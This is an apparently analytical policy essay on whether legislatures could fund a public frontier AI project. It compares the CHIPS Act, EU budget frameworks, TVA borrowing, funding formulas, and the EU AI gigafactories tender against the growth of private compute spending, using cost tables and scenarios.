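The Pentagon wants the contract to triple production, according to the Department of War's *DoW Secures 7-Year Agreements With General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin*. If that takes the full seven years, production will grow by about 17% a year, while private spending that grows by a factor of 1.6 a year triples in 28 months.

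### The CHIPS Act: five years of money in one law

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 is the best recent test of appropriating several years of money at once. It gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidise semiconductor factories and $11 billion for research. The factory money was split into $19 billion for the first fiscal year and $5 billion for each of the next four. A frontier AI project would instead need amounts that rise each year. Congress could have written a rising schedule into the Act, but it would have had to choose the figures in 2022.

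The department took two years to sign its first final award. By the end of January 2025, it had promised up to $30.7 billion to 40 factory projects. In March, President Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the law. Congress kept it and that summer increased a related tax credit from 25% to 35%. As of July 2026, there was no public record of the government withdrawing or reducing any factory award, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

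The new administration changed the terms. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) found that 14 companies had agreed to amendments by April 2026. Intel gave the government 9.9% of its shares, and the department dropped the construction milestones Intel had not yet met. Intel received $7.9 billion, about 60% of what the department had paid out for factories by then.

The research money fared much worse. The department had awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a non-profit created to run a national semiconductor research centre. On 25 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Natcast that the Biden administration had broken federal law by establishing it (Lutnick (2025)). The department treated the agreement as void, and Natcast laid off all its staff the next month.

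The legal objection was that an agency can't create a corporation to do its work without specific permission from Congress. To have some of a company's independence, a public AI project would therefore need that permission in its founding law.

The department's leaders had held up Natcast's research awards and its plans for three laboratories since the start of Trump's term, months before the letter, according to sources cited by AIP. GAO estimated that the change of approach led to the loss of at least two years of planning and $64.1 million. In total, the department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion for research. Four years after the law passed, it had spent only about 5% of that $11 billion.

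Congress had not taken any of this money back, and the department began offering it to companies for other work, often in return for shares. In October 2026, it announced up to $389 million for four firms, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). In November, it announced up to $38 million for Diraq, a quantum computing company (NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026)).

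The law therefore protected the money from yearly votes and shutdowns, but it didn't protect Natcast from a new administration. It may have made Natcast easier to close, because the department didn't need Congress to approve new research funding the following year. The courts could eventually offer more protection. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* suggests the Supreme Court might start enforcing Congress's spending decisions more strictly, though so far the Court has mostly redirected these disputes, as it did with the NIH grants.

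The last of the scheduled factory money arrived in fiscal 2026. Any further direct funding will need a new vote.

### The European Union's seven-year framework

The EU's seven-year spending ceilings are harder to reverse than any of these American laws, because changing them requires unanimity among national governments. If governments have not agreed on a new framework when the old one ends, the ceilings for its final year continue to apply. The 2021–2027 framework allows about €1.2 trillion in spending.

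The same unanimity makes increases difficult. In February 2024, EU leaders agreed to add up to €50 billion in grants and loans for Ukraine, which shows that they can reopen the framework in an emergency. But they took €2.1 billion from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, to help pay for new priorities. The European Commission had also asked for €10 billion for strategic technologies, including digital ones, but got €1.5 billion, all for defence research.

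A framework would not keep a project at the frontier even if nobody reopened it. Suppose a legislature promises a project €70 billion over seven years, while a private competitor spends €10 billion in the first year and increases its spending by a factor of 1.6 each year. A framework with yearly limits would require the project to spend its money evenly. Without them, the project could instead match its competitor's spending until the money ran out.

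| € billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, spent evenly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Public, matching the competitor | 10 | 16 | 25.6 | 18.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private competitor | 10 | 16 | 25.6 | 41.0 | 65.5 | 104.9 | 167.8 |

The evenly funded project has money every year, but by year 7 it spends only 6% of what its competitor does. The other project keeps up with the competitor for three years and runs out of money in the fourth. If private spending doubled every year, the €70 billion would last exactly three years.

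### Borrowing against electricity bills

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federally owned company that supplies electricity to about 10 million people in the south-eastern United States. Since 1959, it has been able to sell bonds and repay them from customers' bills. According to TVA's *Debt and Other Obligations*, the company must charge enough for electricity to cover its debt payments. Its board sets the prices, so repayment doesn't depend on Congress passing a budget on time.

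TVA's revenue rose by 11% in fiscal 2025, from $12.3 billion to $13.7 billion (TVA (2025)). TVA didn't need an appropriation for any of the increase, and it can raise its prices when its costs go up.

TVA still depends on politicians in other ways. Congress limits its outstanding bonds to $30 billion and hasn't raised the limit since 1979. The limit is less than half of what Anthropic is due to pay in a single year under its purchase contracts and leases. The President also appoints TVA's directors. In spring 2025, Trump dismissed some of them, which left the board without a quorum until four new members joined (TVA (2026)).

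A project with nothing to sell can't borrow against revenue as TVA does. CERN could borrow without selling anything because its member states owed it subscriptions, but a project funded by Congress would depend on future appropriations that Congress might not make. Officials can't make the Treasury pay without an appropriation, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* notes, so lenders would charge for that risk or ask for a federal guarantee. The government could borrow the money itself more cheaply than the project could with a guarantee.

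Charging other federal agencies for computing would not solve the problem either, because those agencies would pay from their own appropriations. If the project sold access to the public, it could borrow as TVA does, but premise 6 would no longer apply to it.

### Which problems each device solves

| Device | Slow growth | Interruption | Cost politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price at the start, no expiry date | Solved only up to the sum voted | Mostly solved until the money runs out | Reduced until costs exceed the sum |
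| Advance appropriations | Not solved, and forecasts are older | Solved for shutdowns and stopgaps | Not solved |
| Multi-year procurement | Not solved | Partly solved, but Congress still votes yearly | Reduced if cancelling is expensive |
| Several years in one law | Solved only if the schedule rises fast enough | Mostly solved, except by a hostile administration | Reduced until the money runs out |
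| EU framework | A large increase is possible about every seven years | Mostly solved | Reduced, but overruns compete with other programmes |
| Borrowing against sales | Solved while sales grow, up to the debt limit | Mostly solved | Reduced, because customers pay |

Congress could combine several of these methods, for example by paying for the first cluster in full and providing advance appropriations for electricity and staff. This would protect the project from most shutdowns and late budgets, so Congress could largely fix the problem in premise 4 through legislation. The project's growth would still depend on how much Congress chose to appropriate.

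### A formula instead of a sum

Congress can also let a formula determine the amount. For Social Security and Medicare, the law sets eligibility and benefits, and the Treasury pays whatever they cost. This is called mandatory spending, and it can grow quickly. A fund for veterans exposed to toxic substances received $30.5 billion for fiscal 2025, including $24.5 billion from an earlier law, and $52.7 billion for 2026. That increase of about 73% was faster than the growth in the big technology companies' capital spending in 2025.

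In principle, Congress could write a similar law for frontier compute. The law might give a public project an amount equal to one-fifth of what the largest private developer spent on compute the year before. The project's budget would then grow with the market, a year behind, without a yearly vote.

Such a law would probably be constitutional. In 2024, the Supreme Court upheld the standing funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws money from the central bank up to a limit set by a formula. The Court held that an appropriation need only identify a source of money and a purpose.

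Legislators would have strong reasons to refuse. They would be accepting a cost that has no upper limit and is determined by private companies. A later Congress could also change the formula. In July 2025, Congress cut the consumer bureau's funding limit by nearly half, again by a simple majority in the Senate.

A funding formula is the best reply to premise 6 because it could provide both growth and steadiness without sales. But the project's cost would multiply publicly, and each increase would give opponents another reason to repeal the law. Premise 6 is therefore too strong as a claim about what a legislature could enact, but more convincing as a claim about how long the law would last. Congress has kept paying for veterans' care partly because millions of voters use it or know someone who does. A public AI project might gain similar support by giving the public free access to its models,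 but it would then also have to pay for the computing those users needed.

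## How much a public frontier AI project would need, and whether it could be voted

A European think tank has estimated the cost of a public AI centre. Researchers at Epoch AI have calculated what the United States could buy with the share of its income that it once spent on the atomic bomb or on NASA during Apollo. The European Union has begun to fund large AI data centres, and its progress gives some idea of how much of such a cost governments will approve.

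### A European centre for €30 billion to €35 billion

In 2024, the International Center for Future Generations (now the Centre for Future Generations, or CFG) proposed a European AI institution modelled loosely on CERN, the physics laboratory. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimated that matching the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026 would take 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each containing two AI chips, on at most five campuses. They put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years.

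| Item | Assumption | € billion over three years |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 units | 200,000 at €65,000 each | 13 |
| Connections between chips | 28% extra within racks, 15% between racks | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling and on-site power | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | 6.5 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Electricity | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | 1.5 |
| Maintenance and administration | A single estimate | 1 |
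| Total | | 31.5 |

The assumptions imply about €0.9 billion for electricity and €5.6 billion for connections, but the differences almost cancel out. The bigger problem is that the estimate is two years old. Excluding staff costs, the plan costs €27 billion, or about $31 billion at the exchange rate in ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute in just over nine months. The comparison is slightly unfair to the centre, which would own its chips and could keep using them after the third year.

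The International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a centre funded mainly by the EU, member countries and large private partners. Companies could also pay for particular research programmes, and the centre would license its technology and rent out computing capacity. Premise 6 would therefore apply only in part, because the centre would have something to sell. But its own researchers couldn't use the chips it rented out, and private partners have so far given the EU's supercomputing programme almost none of the money they were meant to contribute.

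Juijn and colleagues describe rental as a fallback too, saying that if the research failed, the centre could recover most of its infrastructure investment by renting its clusters to companies and universities. That seems optimistic, because newer chips would soon reduce the rent those clusters could earn.

They also argue that a small centre would be a worse investment than a large one. Users flock to the best models, so half the money might produce much less than half the benefit. If they are right, the plan is badly suited to ordinary budget politics, because legislatures often settle disputes over large requests by approving only part of the money.

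### What Europe has voted so far

In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. By the time the tender opened on 30 July 2026, the plan was for up to seven sites, funded by up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026).

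The *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, requires each site to have the computing power of at least 75,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. JUPITER, EuroHPC JU's most powerful machine for AI, has the equivalent of about 24,000. Each chip in a GB200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so CFG's centre would have had the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100s, more than seven gigafactories with the equivalent of 100,000 each.

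Public money for the EU's AI Gigafactories will buy computing time rather than pay for construction. Open Future's critical analysis *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU can promise to buy time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that participating countries must at least match this.

Suppose a gigafactory costs €5 billion, of which €4 billion is for computing equipment. The EU can promise up to €680 million in purchases, and if the host country promises the same, public purchases would total about €1.4 billion. The operators would still have to raise the €5 billion before receiving those payments. Before the tender opened, EuroHPC JU expected such payments to run over about five years, or around €270 million a year plus an allowance for the operators' financing costs.

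*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) points out that the EU has committed only €1 billion so far. That would cover its maximum share of one and a half gigafactories. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) confirms that most of the public money will come from that budget. If member countries match only the first €1 billion, the public commitment is €2 billion, or about 6% of the price of CFG's centre.

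### Waiting for eighteen treasuries

An informal first round for AI gigafactories drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. EuroHPC JU then planned to open the formal tender no earlier than February 2026, and opened it at the end of July with a deadline of 12 November.

In October it extended the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that nobody had yet submitted a bid. This may not mean much, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for large contracts usually submit late.

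In the second extension, on 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for one of the tender's two parts to 4 February 2027 so that governments could "complete their national budgetary procedures". The deadline for the other part stayed at 3 December. By Agence Europe's count, eighteen member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement, and each had to get its share approved in its own budget.

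EuroHPC JU had foreseen the problem, and its earlier guidance let a government that hadn't passed its 2026 budget make a provisional promise, as long as it made a firm one six weeks before bidding closed. That still wasn't enough time. Meanwhile, a group of companies including Nokia and the telecoms operator Telia was preparing a bid with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026).

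The two extensions give the part with the later deadline 12 more weeks. EuroHPC JU originally expected to choose winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. If its decisions slip by the same 12 weeks, the last site might open in late 2028.

### Why a gigafactory is not a CERN for AI

CFG said in early 2025 that the EU's smaller "AI factories" lacked the scale, research strategy and governance needed to develop frontier AI. The gigafactories partly fix the lack of scale. But their operators will rent computing capacity to many users and have no mandate to build a frontier model or solve a particular research problem.

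Open Future raises a different objection, that Europe could end up subsidising data centres for the firms it wants to depend on less. The tender lets big cloud companies, including American ones, be a site's main customers at first, and the services they run there may be exempt from some of the tender's rules on European control. Those companies are also the most likely to need so much capacity.

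The EU designed the gigafactories to have paying customers from the start, probably in part because it didn't expect national budgets to cover the full cost. They are therefore a poor test of whether governments can fund a project that sells nothing. They are better evidence of how long joint public funding takes, since even promising a minority share has taken longer than planned.

### What a Manhattan Project's share of GDP could buy

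*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) starts from the peak cost of the Manhattan Project, about 0.4% of US GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA's whole budget peaked at about 0.8% of GDP during Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion a year.

They then assumed that a national project spent $244 billion a year for three years and put 80% of it into chips and related hardware. The computing power available per dollar would improve by 30% a year. Finally, the project would use everything it had bought for one training run lasting 100 days, at 40% of the chips' maximum speed and in a number format that doubles that speed:

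0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

This is nearly 6,000 times the computation that Epoch estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. The Manhattan Project's share would buy half as much computation.

Berg and Ho tried a second method, in which the government pools most of the AI hardware in the United States. By projecting Nvidia's sales, they estimated that this would equal 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. Running them would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. They thought that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this, and that the generating capacity might cost only about $8 billion.

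They assumed ample money and political support, so their calculation can't show that Congress would approve that much money. They also left out how much such a large buyer would raise chip prices, and warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off supplies. Developers also normally need time for smaller test runs, and more money can't shorten that time much.

Private spending has grown a lot since the July 2025 estimate. If the four big technology companies raised their capital spending by another 60% in 2026, it would come to about $640 billion. A public project that received the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would have a budget equal to 19% of that amount, and one that received the Apollo-era share would have 38%.

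A public project with $122 billion a year would still start with much more than the $70.7 billion Anthropic is due to pay in the 12 months to September 2027. But it would only roughly match the average of about $117 billion a year that Anthropic has agreed to pay after that.

Berg and Ho note that a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation in November 2024. Two years later, the Senate's draft ceiling for Genesis-related work was $467.8 million. Spending the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did would take about 260 times that amount.

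### No customers to serve

A public project would not need the computers that answer customers' requests, which took about 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026. It could therefore have done the same research for about 73% of what Anthropic spent on compute.

This is a useful discount, but it doesn't slow the growth of the remaining bill. If private research spending grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, the remaining 73% reaches the size of the original full bill in eight months, or in less than six months if spending doubles every year. Even if serving customers took half of a company's compute, the discount would delay the full bill by only a year to 18 months.

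For each dollar of sales, Anthropic spends 15 cents on computing to serve customers. A public project without customers would save the 15 cents but lose the dollar, so taxpayers would have to cover all of its smaller bill.

### Aiming behind the frontier, or at safety

Juijn and colleagues propose that Europe pursue three to ten research programmes that companies have neglected, aimed at making AI trustworthy, rather than try to beat American companies at what they already do. One programme might try to prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits, while another might study how models work internally. Juijn and colleagues want the centre to try several at once because any one could easily fail.

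CFG's second report cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced a strong model with relatively few resources, as evidence that the biggest spender won't always win. A good idea can save a lot of compute, but a company with more chips can usually copy it once it is public and apply it on a larger scale.

How much money this approach saves depends on what "behind the frontier" means. Matching a particular old model gets cheaper every year, but staying a fixed time behind the leaders doesn't. If private spending doubles every year, a project that spends what the leaders spent two years earlier needs a quarter of their current budget, but its own budget must also double every year. If private spending grows by 60% a year instead, the project needs 39% of the leaders' budget, and its own must grow by 60% a year.

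A steady public budget is therefore enough for a project that accepts falling further behind. Much safety research can be done this way, because researchers can learn a lot from smaller models and from models that other developers have released, but some can't, because certain problems may appear only in the most capable systems. Juijn and colleagues expect that whichever approach works best will eventually need a great deal of compute to become competitive. The centre would then face the original funding problem, unless a company took over the work.

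So this is a good reason to build a public AI project, but it mostly concedes that the project would be outspent.

### Rich states and reluctant legislatures

Europe could afford a serious attempt at frontier AI if its governments wanted one badly enough. CFG's plan would cost about €10.5 billion a year, less than 0.06% of the European Union's GDP of more than €18 trillion. If the EU spent 0.4% of GDP, the share the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, it would have more than €70 billion a year.

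After Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany set up a defence fund worth about three times the price of CFG's centre. A comparable shock in AI might lead legislatures to vote for similar funding. People who believe such a shock is likely in the next few years have good reason to doubt that legislatures will stay as cautious as they are now.

But the funding argument is about whether legislators would approve the money, not whether a country has it. Germany's fund was a single large sum, while matching the frontier would require legislators to approve a larger request every year, including years in which nothing frightening happened.

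### Restricting or taking over private compute

A government could lower the amount it has to match instead of raising its own spending. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the leading American developers' compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much. Even without more money, this would probably bring a given size of training run forward by about a year.

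The president already has some of the necessary powers. The Defense Production Act lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first, though it still has to pay for them. Berg and Ho point out that the government used the law more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. Seizing data centres would be harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes.

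A takeover would also soon lose its effect without further spending. Berg and Ho value the US stock of AI hardware in mid-2025 at $99 billion, assuming chips lose their value over four years. Replacing a quarter of even this much smaller stock each year would cost about $25 billion. If the government stopped selling access to the models, it would have to ask Congress for the money.

A legal cap on private compute would need almost no appropriation. If a law limited companies' spending growth to 5% a year and the public budget grew at the same rate, the gap between them would stop widening. Alternatively, a law could require each large developer to give a tenth of its computing capacity to the public project. The project's resources would then grow with the industry's, without a vote on each increase. Companies would fight either law, and foreign developers would gain an advantage unless their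 governments adopted something similar.

This reply is the strongest objection to the conclusion of the funding argument, because it could work even if all six premises are true. It is mainly available to countries that host a lot of frontier compute, since European governments can't take over data centres in Texas. In 2024, Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 specialised AI chips in the EU's shared supercomputers, while Microsoft alone was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million.

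### Five years of a €35 billion project

If European governments voted €35 billion for three years in a single law and the project followed CFG's cost plan, staff would cost €4.5 billion in total, leaving about €10 billion a year for compute.

In year 2, the buildings turn out to cost 62% more than planned, which is Flyvbjerg's average overrun for buildings. CFG's plan sets aside €6.5 billion for them, so the overrun is about €4 billion. The €35 billion vote exceeds CFG's €31.5 billion estimate by €3.5 billion, and this reserve covers most of the overrun. The project can still buy nearly all the planned chips, but none of the extra ones the reserve would have paid for.

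The governments agree to keep funding the project at the same yearly rate after year 3, but they vote six months late. As a result, half of the compute spending planned for year 4 moves into year 5.

The rival is a single company whose compute spending starts at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, about €34 billion a year. If 73% of that goes to research and internal use, the public project has to match €25 billion in the first year. The table leaves out compute for customers and the €4 billion that the public project loses to the overrun.

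| € billion of research compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public project | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 46 |
| Rival that doubles its spending every year | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 775 |
| Rival that grows by a factor of 1.6 a year | 25 | 40 | 64 | 102 | 164 | 395 |
| Rival whose spending stalls | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 125 |
| Rival whose spending falls by 30% a year | 25 | 17.5 | 12.3 | 8.6 | 6 | 69 |

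The company spends more than the public project over the five years in every case. The project spends more in a single year only if the company's budget keeps falling, and then only in year 5, when the project is also catching up on delayed purchases.

The overrun and the late vote make little difference, because the original sum was too small and didn't grow. Without them, the project would have spent €50 billion on useful compute instead of €46 billion. Compared with a rival that doubles its spending every year, that would raise the project's spending from 5.9% of the rival's total to 6.5%.

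The late vote would not have to shut the project down either, because the project owns its chips. By CFG's figures, staff, electricity and maintenance cost about €2.3 billion a year. If the project saved €1.2 billion from the first vote, it could keep its existing machines running for the six months.

To match a rival that had stopped growing, the governments would have to vote two and a half times as much annual funding for compute. To match one growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, they would need €395 billion over five years, an average of a little more than 0.4% of the EU's GDP a year. That total is affordable, but €164 billion of it, about 0.9% of GDP, would fall in year 5 alone.

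Private spending is less likely to fall as early as year 2, because long contracts like Anthropic's would probably delay the cuts. If a crash did come that soon, a public project with money already voted could buy chips and half-built data centres at a discount. But its funding would come up for renewal at the end of year 3, after its rival had already cut research spending by half. Its supporters would then have to persuade legislators to keep paying for a technology that investors were abandoning.
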